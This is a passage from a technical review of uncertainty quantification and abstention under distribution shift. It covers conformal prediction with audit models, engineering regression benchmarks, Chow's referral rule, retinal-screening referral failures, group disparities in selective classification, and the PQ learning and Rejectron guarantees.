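### Auditing the old model with a few new labels

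Zhou and colleagues assume that the developers have a small sample from the target population with known outcomes. The developers use part of it to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model will be right about a given case. This task is easier to learn than the original one and requires no assumption about the kind of shift. They use the rest for calibration, which makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable again.

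One version replaces the old model's confidence with the audit model's. If the old model predicts a tumour and the audit model gives that prediction a 60% chance of being right, the method treats the probability of a tumour as 60%. Another version groups cases by audit score and calibrates so that coverage holds in each group as well as overall.

That guarantee applies to the groups the audit model defines, which may not match the cases where the old model is actually unreliable. Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit on how much coverage those cases can lose through this mismatch. If 10% of patients are truly in the unreliable group and the audit model puts 2% of all patients in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage for the truly unreliable group falls from 90% to 68%.

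Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue images, using a tumour classifier from one hospital and a target population in which 10% of the images came from another. Every method reached 90% coverage overall. Standard conformal prediction covered too few of the cases on which the classifier was unreliable, and all the audited versions covered more of them without making the average prediction set much larger. The smallest target sample had 200 labelled images, about 20 of them from the new hospital, which is very few for both training and calibration. They say the method's main limitation is the quality of the audit model.

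### Seven engineering datasets

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets at three levels of shift. At the first level, they split the data into training and test sets at random. At the second, the "soft" shift, the two sets overlapped but had different mixes of cases. For most datasets, a case one standard deviation above average on a chosen variable, such as temperature, had about 4.5 times the importance weight of an average case. At the third, the "hard" shift, the training data contained little or nothing like the test cases. The table describes the hard shifts and gives the results for the weighted conformal method, the only one that could abstain.

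| Quantity predicted | Training cases | Test cases | Answer rate | Coverage when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Cured up to 28 days | Cured longer | 3% | 67% |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 0% | n/a |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 5% | 93% |
| Drag on a yacht | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 0% | n/a |
| Wear in a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 0% | n/a |
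| Remaining life of a jet engine | One type of fault | A second type as well | 63% | 97% |
| Carbon monoxide in city air | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 32% | 95% |

The methods included the Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles described earlier. Four others model the spread of outcomes directly. NGBoost uses decision trees to fit a normal distribution, and the other three predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles with a forest, boosted trees (LightGBM) or a network. The last four methods are conformal. One of them, conformal quantile regression, starts with the range between two predicted quantiles and adjusts its width using the calibration errors.

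Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on source data only and ran each experiment five times. The next table shows the average coverage of the 95% intervals across the datasets. It also shows their average width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
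| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| LightGBM quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
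| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% (when answering) | 36% |

On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset, as the theory predicts. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only modestly in most cases, but coverage in the worst group was usually 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. For three datasets, the groups were ranges of the variable that had shifted, so the worst group tended to be the part of the target population least like the training data. The conformal Gaussian process and the weighted method, the two methods whose intervals respond to the shift, had the smallest gaps between average and worst-group coverage.

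Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always answer had average coverage between 40% and 75%. A statistical test showed no consistent ranking among them, though with only seven datasets it could easily miss a real difference. Their average coverage was 46% on the five datasets where the models extrapolated beyond the training range, and 81% on the jet engine and air quality data, where the inputs overlapped with the training inputs. Coverage generally fell most where the predictions themselves became much worse.

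The jet engine data also show that calibration can fail without any shift between populations. Each engine has many readings, so splitting individual readings between training and calibration put the same engines in both sets. The model's errors on the calibration readings were then smaller than its errors on new engines. Compared with keeping each engine's readings together, this reduced the coverage of split conformal intervals on new engines from 96% to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining life.

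### How models extrapolate

The building data show why coverage depends on the type of model. Heating load rises with glazing area. In one run, the researchers trained models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and used them to predict heating load for buildings with 40%, where the true average was 25.4 kWh per square metre.

A decision tree splits each input at a few thresholds and gives the same prediction for every value beyond the last one. The tree-based models therefore predicted 22.8 at 40% glazing, the same value as at 25%. Their intervals also stopped changing and covered only 2% to 4% of the test buildings. Conformal calibration could not correct this, because it adds a margin based on errors inside the training range. If those errors were mostly below 1, the interval would run from 21.8 to 23.8 and miss the true average.

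Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, change the trees so that a rule is given less weight when an input lies outside the range of its training data. If no rule applies, the model marks the input as unknown and abstains. This addresses inputs outside the observed range, but there are still no known outcomes for them.

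A Gaussian process's prediction returns to its starting average far from the training data, and its interval widens. At 40% glazing, it predicted 21.9, which was further from the truth than the trees' prediction. Across the seven datasets, the two Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage among methods that always give a prediction, but also the widest intervals. On the ship turbine data, one version covered every test case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes.

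The ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5, the closest of the three predictions. Its networks extrapolate in straight lines, which works if the true relation is roughly straight. Across all the datasets, its intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, because its members disagreed more there, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error. But the intervals were still too narrow and covered only 60% of cases. Multiplying all the widths by some factor might fix this, but finding the factor could require outcomes from the target population. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor found on source data would work.

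### Tuning on source data

Developers cannot solve the problem by choosing better settings on the source data. Lawal and colleagues compared tuned and default settings 280 times at each level of shift. Under hard shift, the improvement on source validation data had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the improvement on test data, compared with 0.33 for a random test split and 0.40 under soft shift. The tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of the hard-shift comparisons.

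The correlation is near zero because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Choosing the Gaussian process kernel on source data raised the conformal version's coverage from 25% to 72% on the building data but lowered it from 100% to 54% on the ship turbine data. This fits Young's earlier point that data from inside the training range cannot show which Gaussian process is right outside it.

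### Why the weighted method abstains

Under hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining was reasonable there, since no calibration errors came from the region being predicted. But on the concrete dataset, the method gave intervals for about eight cases per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

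The method also abstained often under soft shift, on 54% of the building cases and 76% of the yacht cases. Errors in estimating the weights could have caused this, so Lawal and colleagues repeated the soft-shift test on six datasets with the exact weights, which they knew from the formula that created the shift. The method abstained on 28% of cases with the exact weights, slightly more than the 26% with estimated weights.

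The cause was a small effective sample size, about 12 for the building data. If 12 calibration cases carry nearly all the weight, a new case like them has about one thirteenth of the weight, or 7.7%, which is over the 5% limit. Reducing that share requires more calibration cases like these, rather than better estimates of the weights.

Lawal and colleagues recommend monitoring the effective sample size, but this may not reveal a lack of overlap, as in the earlier example with no members of B. For the building data, the effective sample size was higher under hard shift, at 47, than under soft shift, even though the method abstained on every case under hard shift.

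### When the rule itself has changed

As in the sepsis example, weighting cannot correct a conditional shift, and the weighted method might not abstain. If a second hospital admits exactly the same mix of patients as the first but keeps everyone two days longer, every importance weight is 1. The method then returns the first hospital's intervals, and many patients stay longer than the upper limits of those intervals.

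The air quality data come from a low-cost sensor on an Italian street. Its winter readings were mostly within the range of its earlier ones, but cold weather and ageing changed how the readings related to the true level of carbon monoxide. In one run, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true level in 69% to 74% of hours in each month from December to March, and those from conformal quantile regression contained it in 86% to 93%. On held-out hours from before December, coverage was 93% to 97%, so testing on the earlier months did not reveal that coverage would fall.

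The weighted method had 95% coverage on the third of winter hours for which it gave an interval, and 97% on the jet engines for which it gave one. These are good results, but the theory does not guarantee this coverage under a conditional shift.

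## When should a model decline to answer, and what does declining cost?

The weighted conformal method abstained whenever its interval would have been infinite. Most models always produce an answer, so someone has to decide which answers to use and which cases to pass to an expert. Passing on a case may prevent an error, but it takes the expert's time and delays the answer.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for this decision goes back to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Count each error as a cost of 1 and each referral as a cost of c, between 0 and 1. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, give the average cost per case as

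(share of cases answered wrongly) + c × (share of cases referred)

If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of c, then answering a case with a chance of error e adds e to the total loss on average, and referring it adds c. The model should therefore refer the case when e is greater than c. If a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

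The rule needs the true chance of error, but a model can supply only an estimate. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each prediction for 1,000 patients from a new population, but only 60% of the predictions are right. If a referral counts as a tenth of an error, the rule refers a patient only when the chance of error is above 10%. The model's estimate is 5%, so it answers every time and makes 400 errors. Referring all 1,000 patients would have counted as only 100 errors.

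Even with a perfect estimate, the number of referrals can change with the population. In the two-group example, the model is wrong for 5% of A and 20% of B. If a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer for everyone in A and refer everyone in B. This policy is right in both populations, but it refers 100 out of 1,000 people in the source and 700 out of 1,000 in the target. In the target, the policy results in 15 errors and 700 referrals, which together are as bad as 85 errors. If the model always answered, it would make 155 errors.

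### Error rates and answer rates

Selective prediction means letting a model abstain. Researchers usually evaluate it by ranking the test cases in order of confidence and plotting the error on the answered cases against the share of cases answered. If the model tends to be less confident on the cases it gets wrong, the error falls as it answers fewer cases.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions on source data. It assigns 95% confidence to 50 of them, 80% to 30 and 60% to 20, and makes 2, 6 and 8 errors in these three groups. On the target data, the groups are the same size, but the model makes 10, 12 and 12 errors.

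| Cases answered | Answer rate | Error, source | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 16% | 34% |
| Confidence of 80% or more | 80% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Confidence of 95% | 50% | 4% | 20% |

The confidence is still useful for ranking the target cases, since the error falls as the model answers fewer of them. But developers who chose a threshold of 80% to keep the error at 10% would get an error of 27.5% on these cases, and no other threshold would bring it down to 10%.

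A threshold set on source data may therefore fail even when the curve is good. Researchers draw the curve using outcomes from the target, which developers usually lack when they set the threshold. Liang and colleagues say their tests measure only the potential of different confidence scores, and they leave the choice of threshold to future work. A hospital could instead refer a fixed share of its new patients, which requires only their inputs. This would control the workload but not the error rate.

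### Questions from another source

When familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together, a single threshold for declining can be wrong for both. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT to answer questions using Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an even mixture of similar questions and questions from one of five other collections. It correctly answered 81% of the familiar questions, 40% to 48% of those from four of the other collections, and 18% of those from the fifth. Referring every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers.

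When BERT's confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Suppose referring a question is 30% as bad as answering it wrongly, so BERT should refer any question where its chance of error is above 30%. At 60% confidence, it should then answer the familiar questions, where that chance is about 20%, and refer the unfamiliar ones, where it is about 55%. A threshold on confidence alone can't separate them, because the confidence is the same for both.

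Kamath and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether BERT's answer was right, as Zhou and colleagues later did with their audit model. Its inputs were BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half its training questions were like those BERT was trained on, and half came from an unfamiliar collection that was not used in the test. When 80% of the answers given had to be right, BERT could answer 48% of the questions if its own confidence determined when to decline, and 56% if the second model did. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have allowed it to answer 75%.

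The extra collection helped most when it resembled the test collection. No collection helped much with questions that required combining several facts. The second model had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source, because then only the order of the confidence scores mattered.

Running BERT 30 times with dropout and averaging its confidence gave an answer rate of 57%. Replacing the average with the variance across the runs, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, lowered the rate to 25%.

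Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model that handles images and text, on 300 questions about videos. With up to 18 frames from each video, a confidence threshold reduced the error from 24% to 9% by cutting the answer rate from 99% to 64%. With six frames, the same threshold cut the answer rate further, to 54%, and the error stayed at about 9%, which is what a user would want. With only about 160 questions answered, though, the error could have risen by a few points without the test detecting it. Ortiz considers the result a failure because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 although it had a third of the evidence. Ortiz also distinguishes this loss of information from an ordinary covariate shift, since six frames may not contain the answer at all.

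### Eye disease more severe than any in training

The RETINA benchmark tests referral under two shifts, using photographs of the retina. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Human graders had rated each image from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and the networks predicted whether the rating was 2 or higher. Band and colleagues compared a plain network, one with dropout, and four that used forms of variational inference, testing each kind alone and in ensembles of three. They referred the images whose average prediction had the highest entropy.

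In the severity test, the training data contained no images rated 3 or 4, and all 3,524 test images had one of those ratings. The table gives each method's accuracy on the images it kept. The last column gives the AUC for using uncertainty to distinguish the severe images from familiar ones.

| Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred | AUC, severe or familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 0.44 |
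| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% | 0.57 |
| Dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.35 |
| Variational ensemble | 73.5% | 87.4% | 94.2% | 0.60 |
| Radial variational ensemble | 54.4% | 58.0% | 60.6% | 0.80 |

Without referral, the deep ensemble missed the disease in about 900 eyes. After it referred half of the images, it missed about 180 cases in the other half. Referring half of the images at random would have left about 450 missed cases.

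The last column is almost the reverse of the others. The radial ensemble was the best at recognising severe images as unfamiliar, but referral barely improved its accuracy. Dropout was more certain about the severe images than about familiar ones, yet it was the most accurate at every referral rate. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease, so a network that has learned the moderate signs can reasonably be more confident about severe cases, although Band and colleagues had expected a good model to be more uncertain about them.

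The test is easier than clinical use in one respect, because every eye in the severe set is diseased and a model that called every eye diseased would score 100%. The researchers also ranked the severe images only against each other. If a clinic used dropout to refer the most uncertain half of all its patients, it would probably refer fewer than half of the severe cases, because dropout gives them lower uncertainty than the others.

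### From the United States to India

In the country test, networks trained on 35,126 American images classified 2,929 Indian ones. The two sets differed in patients, cameras, image quality and share of diseased eyes. Before referral, all twelve methods had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones, and nearly all met the British health service's minimum standard for automated screening, which only the dropout methods had met on the American images. Referral lowered the AUC on the Indian images for nine of the twelve methods.

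| Method | AUC: none, 50%, 70% referred | Accuracy: none, 50%, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.92, 0.80, 0.55 | 86.2%, 87.6%, 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.94, 0.91, 0.67 | 87.5%, 92.4%, 90.1% |
| Dropout | 0.94, 0.87, 0.65 | 86.8%, 88.1%, 88.2% |
| Variational ensemble | 0.93, 0.95, 0.94 | 87.0%, 93.7%, 94.0% |

Referring half of the images raised the accuracy of all twelve methods, though only slightly for some. Band and colleagues' conclusion that for most methods the uncertainty was no better than random referral is therefore too harsh if accuracy is the measure. Accuracy and AUC can diverge when few healthy eyes remain. Suppose a model keeps 900 diseased eyes and 100 healthy ones, and gives half of the healthy eyes scores as high as those of the diseased eyes. Its accuracy is 95%, but its AUC is 0.75.

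Srivastava, Patel and colleagues studied the same shift in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (2023). Their plain network's AUC fell from 0.94 without referral to 0.91 when it referred half of the Indian images, and to 0.82 when it referred 70%. A 2023 workshop abstract on the same disease, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, calls such drops "catastrophic".

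Srivastava and colleagues trace the failure to false positives. The networks were usually uncertain when they missed the disease, but often very confident when they mistook a healthy Indian eye for a diseased one. These confident errors remained among the answered cases no matter how many cases the networks referred.

A shift in the scores could produce this pattern. Suppose a network gives healthy American eyes scores centred on −2 and diseased ones scores centred on 2, and classifies an eye as diseased if its score is above 0. If Indian cameras add 2 to every score, the healthy scores centre on 0 and the diseased ones on 4. The order of the scores is the same, so the AUC without referral does not change, but the network now classifies half of the healthy eyes as diseased. Referring the eyes with scores closest to 0 removes the most typical healthy eyes first, and half of the remaining healthy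 eyes are still misclassified, however many eyes are referred. Moving the boundary to 2 would solve the problem, but a hospital would have to know that the scores had shifted. Like the different monitors in the sepsis example, such cameras would cause a conditional shift as well as a change in the inputs.

Srivastava and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, pretraining a transformer on unlabelled images from both countries. The model had an AUC of 0.95 before referral, but its performance dropped just as sharply. The pretraining had separated the images by country more strongly than by disease. Adding dropout did not solve the problem either. They report that they solved it by combining other kinds of pretraining with new referral rules, which typically improved performance by more than 10%.

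Band and colleagues also improved both the predictions and the referrals considerably by using some labelled images from India to choose the networks' settings, without training on them. American data alone would have led to the wrong choice of method. The dropout ensemble was the best method on American images at every referral rate, but its AUC in India fell to 0.62 when it referred 70% of the images.

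### Satellite images under cloud

The benefit of abstention changes as a shift grows and accuracy declines. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite pictures or everyday photographs. They tested the classifiers on four collections of satellite and aerial images, to which they added increasing amounts of artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five levels of cloud and 15% at the fifth.

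Lehmann and colleagues then withheld the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. As the cloud or noise increased, the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero. For four of the 16 encoders, one under cloud and three under sensor noise, withholding predictions slightly reduced accuracy. They conclude that abstention cannot avoid the errors because the classifiers assign them high confidence.

The gain from withholding predictions shrinks partly for arithmetic reasons. At 84% accuracy, withholding 10% of the predictions can raise accuracy to at most 93%, a gain of nine points, and only if every withheld prediction is wrong. At 15% accuracy, it can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, a gain of less than two points. Withholding only 10% would be a poor policy for such a model anyway. Under Chow's rule, a classifier that is wrong 85% of the time and cannot tell which of its answers are right should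 refer every case, unless a referral is more than 0.85 times as bad as an error.

The study's other, more informative measure is the area under the curve of error against answer rate, minus the area that a perfect ranking would give, so 0 is ideal. It rose from 0.04 on clean images to 0.19 at the third level of cloud and 0.20 at the fifth. A rough calculation from the average accuracies gives about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 for a random ranking. Confidence therefore still ranked the predictions better than chance, but its proportional advantage was much smaller than on clean images.

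### Who benefits from abstention?

Abstention can lower a model's average error while doing little for one group or making its results worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue often goes with the outcome. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so a network can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no drain. The Stanford AI Lab calls these patients the most clinically relevant group, because nobody has treated them yet.

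Abstaining on the least confident predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half of the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

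Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is right for 80% of the first group, 60% of the second and 40% of the third. With a confidence threshold of 1, the model declines every case with a margin between −1 and 1, and its accuracy on the rest becomes 93%, 68% and 32%. For a wide class of distributions that includes the normal, Jones and colleagues prove that declining more often raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

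These groups all appeared in the training data, so the tests do not cover a missing group. If people used the model where the worst group was more common, however, the overall benefit of abstention would shrink or disappear. (Jones and colleagues define the groups partly by the outcome, so a change in their mix would not be a pure covariate shift.)

Models trained with group DRO, which minimizes loss on the worst-performing labelled group, had similar accuracy across groups when they answered every input. Letting them abstain then raised accuracy at about the same rate in every group.

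### Better ways to rank the cases

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the ideal score for deciding which cases to answer from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. The score is

p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c is the density of the inputs the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, this ranks cases in the same order as the chance of being right, which is the order Chow's rule requires. How common an input is cancels out of the ratio, so this score differs from the importance weight, the ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

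If a classifier is calibrated, its highest probability gives the ideal order for choosing which cases to decline. Liang and colleagues prefer the gap between the two highest raw scores, because the order of the probabilities can depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the top class leads its only close rival by 1 in one case, and leads each of ten rivals by 2 in another. The highest probabilities are 73% and 42%. Multiplying every score by 4 changes no prediction, but the probabilities become 98.2% and 99.7%, so the second case now ranks first. Temperature scaling rescales the scores in this way, so with more than two classes it can change which cases a hospital refers.

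The gap ranks the second case first on either scale, so its ranking is more stable. That ranking isn't always right, because the first case deserves more trust if the original probabilities are accurate. Heng and Soh prove that the gap gives the ideal order if the classifier is calibrated and almost all the probability belongs to the top two classes.

Liang and colleagues tested the scores on a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and photographs of classes the network had not learned. With most scores, the error rose again at the lowest answer rates, almost to its level without abstention, because some of the most confident predictions were wrong. The error did not rise again with the gap or with a score based on the nearest neighbours.

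Heng and Soh also propose new scores that estimate the ratio from distances. One score compares a new case's distance from the nearest training cases the classifier got right with its distance from the nearest ones it got wrong. They report that their methods consistently beat existing scores on image and text tasks under covariate shift. They define covariate shift loosely, so that it includes a move from photographs of cats to paintings of cats.

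This score depends on the ratio of the two distances, so it doesn't penalise a case for being far from both. A case 2 units from the nearest correct one and 4 from the nearest wrong one gets the same score as one at 20 and 40. The proof that the score is ideal assumes that the number of correct and wrong cases around every input keeps growing, so it doesn't apply to a group missing from the training data. There may also be too few wrong cases to measure from, since large networks often classify almost all their training data correctly.

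### The people who handle the referrals

Band and colleagues suggest that a clinic that needs 95% accuracy can use a referral curve to find how many cases it must refer, and that one whose experts can review 20% of patients can use it to find what accuracy to expect. Both uses assume that the curve still holds for the new population. In the two-group example, a clinic staffed for 100 referrals per 1,000 patients would need to handle 700. If its experts could see only 200, the model would have to make predictions for the other 500 members of B, and about 100 of those would be wrong. A clinic that adopted automated screening because it had few specialists would find the extra referrals especially hard to handle.

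All 700 referrals in that example come from group B. Its members would wait longer than members of group A, although they might also receive better care. The longer wait is harder to justify if the extra referrals do not protect the group from errors. In the example with normally distributed margins, the model answers for 47% of the group that starts at 80% accuracy but only 33% of the group that starts at 40%, and about two thirds of its answers for the second group are wrong. No expert would review these errors unless the clinic also checked some of the confident predictions.

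Chow's rule also assumes that every referral has the same cost, c, but experts make mistakes too. If an expert's chance of error on a case is h, referring it costs c + h, so the model should abstain only when its own chance of error, e, is greater than c + h. The value of h should come from the referred cases, which may be the hardest ones, since a blurred photograph is difficult for a person as well. Suppose an expert errs on 4% of all images but on 15% of those the model refers, and the model would have erred on 20% of the referred images. If a referral costs a tenth as much as an error, the expected cost is 0.25 of an error for referring an image and 0.20 for using the model's answer, so the clinic would do better to use the model's answer.

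The retina benchmark scores only the images the model keeps, so it cannot show whether experts would do better on the ones it refers. Its reference grades also come from medical graders, so experts scored against them would look almost perfect, even though Band and colleagues note that some of the grades are wrong. To find out, a clinic would have to compare the model with its own experts on the referred cases, using diagnoses that came from neither.

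## Can abstention be guaranteed to work on an unknown population?

The abstention rules described so far rely on a confidence score, which may work on one population and fail on another. Since 2020, theorists have designed procedures that abstain on some cases and provably make few errors on any target population. The guarantees hold however much the target's inputs differ from the source's, as long as the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. They also require strong assumptions about that relationship and, usually, unlabelled data from the target.

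### Why a model that always answers has no guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no model that always answers can guarantee an error below 50% if the source and target do not overlap. For example, suppose a drug helps patients whose level of a hormone is within an unknown interval. The training patients all have levels between 0 and 10, and the drug helped everyone above 4 and nobody below. An interval from 4 to 10 and one from 4 to 20 both fit this data, but they give opposite predictions for a patient at 15.

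Overlap does not remove the problem, because a target population may be concentrated on the inputs a model gets wrong, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations*. A model that errs on one source case in 1,000 could then err on every target case, unless the importance weights are limited. A spammer can cause this deliberately by finding one image that gets past a filter and sending thousands of slight variations of it.

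A model that never answers makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often the model abstains.

### Few errors on the target, few refusals on the source

Goldwasser and colleagues call their model PQ learning, after the letters for the source and target distributions. The learner receives labelled cases from the source and unlabelled cases from the target. It returns a prediction rule and a set of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, both of these shares must be small:

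- the share of target cases that the model answers wrongly
- the share of source cases that the model refuses to answer

This must hold for every pair of populations and every true rule in a known class, such as all intervals.

Refusals are limited on the source, even though people will use the model on the target, because a target population may have nothing in common with the source, and the model may then have to refuse all of it. Where the populations overlap, the source limit also restricts refusals on the target. The refusal rate on the target is at most the rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two populations. In the two-group example, this distance is 0.6, so a model that refuses 1% of the source refuses at most 61% of the target. The importance weights give a tighter limit of 7% here, because no weight exceeds 7.

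The first share is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all target cases, including those the model refuses. A model that answers 10% of target cases and gets half of those answers wrong therefore has an error of only 5%.

### Refusing where the rules disagree

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, first fits a rule h to the source cases. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every source case but disagrees on as many target cases as possible. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share ε of the target cases, Rejectron refuses every input on which they differ and searches again among the remaining cases. It stops when no such rule disagrees with h on more than ε of the target cases.

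In the hormone example, suppose the drug helped the training patients with levels of 4, 5 and 6 but not those with levels of 1, 2, 8 and 9. Let h be the interval from 4 to 6 and let ε be 15%. The ten target patients have levels of 1.5, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.5, 5.5, 7, 8.5, 9.5 and 12. The interval from 3 to 7.5 also fits the training data, but it disagrees with h on the four target patients at 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 7, so Rejectron refuses these four. Every interval that fits the training data gives the same predictions for the other six, so Rejectron stops.

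Rejectron makes a prediction for the patient at 12, far outside the training range, because an interval containing both 6 and 12 would also contain 8 and 9. It abstains on the patient at 3.2, who is well inside the range. A detector based on distance from the training data would have scored the patient at 12 as more anomalous.

Now suppose there are nine training patients, with levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The drug helped none of them, so the rule h predicts that it helps nobody. The target patients have levels of 1.5, 2.5, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. A short interval could lie between any two neighbouring training patients, so the outcome of every target patient is uncertain. A model that refused every uncertain case would refuse all ten, and nearly all new patients from the source. But an interval can fit into only one gap. An interval between 3 and 4 could contain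 three target patients, or 30%, so Rejectron refuses those three. Every other gap contains only one, so Rejectron answers for the other seven and makes at most one error.

This is why the method needs target data. No single patient in the cluster looks unusual, but three patients in the same gap could mean three errors. Goldwasser and colleagues compare such clusters to lung scans showing COVID-19, which may each look normal to a model trained before 2019 but are suspicious as a group.

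The guarantee holds because the true rule is one of the candidates. It fits every source case, so if it disagreed with h on more than ε of the target cases, the search would have continued. Rejectron also never refuses training cases, because every rule it considers agrees with h on all of them. Each round removes more than ε of the target cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which keeps the refused region simple enough that few future source cases are likely to fall into it.

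With n cases from each population and a suitable ε, the source refusal rate is at most ε* and the target error at most 2ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the class, which is 2 for intervals. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows 13% refusals and 26% errors. For a million cases, it allows 1.5% and 3.1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor. Without a shift, the error falls roughly as d/n, so halving it takes about twice as much data instead of four times.

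They tested a simpler version on handwriting. It trains one classifier to separate source from target and abstains on the cases that look most like target cases. The prediction models were trained on eight lowercase letters. Half of one target population was capitals, and half of another was near-copies of eight images that a model had misclassified. With a suitable threshold, the method abstained on few source letters and made few errors on either target. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain from source data alone, had an error rate of 0.8% on the population with capitals but misclassified the near-copies. Both tests favoured the method, because capitals and thousands of copies of the same images are fairly easy to tell from ordinary lowercase letters.

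### A price for each refusal

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, count an error as 1 and a refusal as α, as Chow's rule does. For each target case i, their algorithm chooses a probability of abstaining, aᵢ. It picks these probabilities to minimise the worst-case average cost,

max over g of (1/n) Σ [aᵢ · α + (1 − aᵢ) · |g(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)|]

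where g ranges over all the rules that fit the training data. Developers can calculate this without target outcomes. The true rule is one of the candidates, so the actual cost cannot exceed the worst case.

In the example where the drug helped nobody, suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as a loss of 0.2. Answering all ten cases could lead to three errors, an average loss of 0.30 per case. Refusing the three clustered patients adds 0.06 per case and still risks one error elsewhere, for a total of up to 0.16. The best choice is to refuse each clustered patient with a probability of two thirds. The refusals then add an expected 0.04 and the errors at most 0.10, wherever the interval lies, for a total of at most 0.14. If a refusal counted as a loss of only 0.1, refusing everyone would be best, with a loss of 0.10 per case.

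On average over samples, the cost is at most

α · (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

With d = 2 and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.006. If group B is missing from the source and makes up 70% of the target, the distance is 0.7. With α = 0.1, the bound is then 0.076, slightly more than the loss of 0.07 from refusing exactly the members of B. The algorithm achieves this without labels marking which cases are unfamiliar. It avoids the √(d/n) limit of PQ learning because it minimises the loss on the target directly and gives no separate guarantee on how often it refuses source cases.

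For classification, this method needs the same heavy computation as Rejectron. Kalai and Kanade also give an efficient algorithm for linear regression. It allows noisy outcomes but assumes that the expected outcome is exactly linear in the inputs, which is false for data like the y = x² example.

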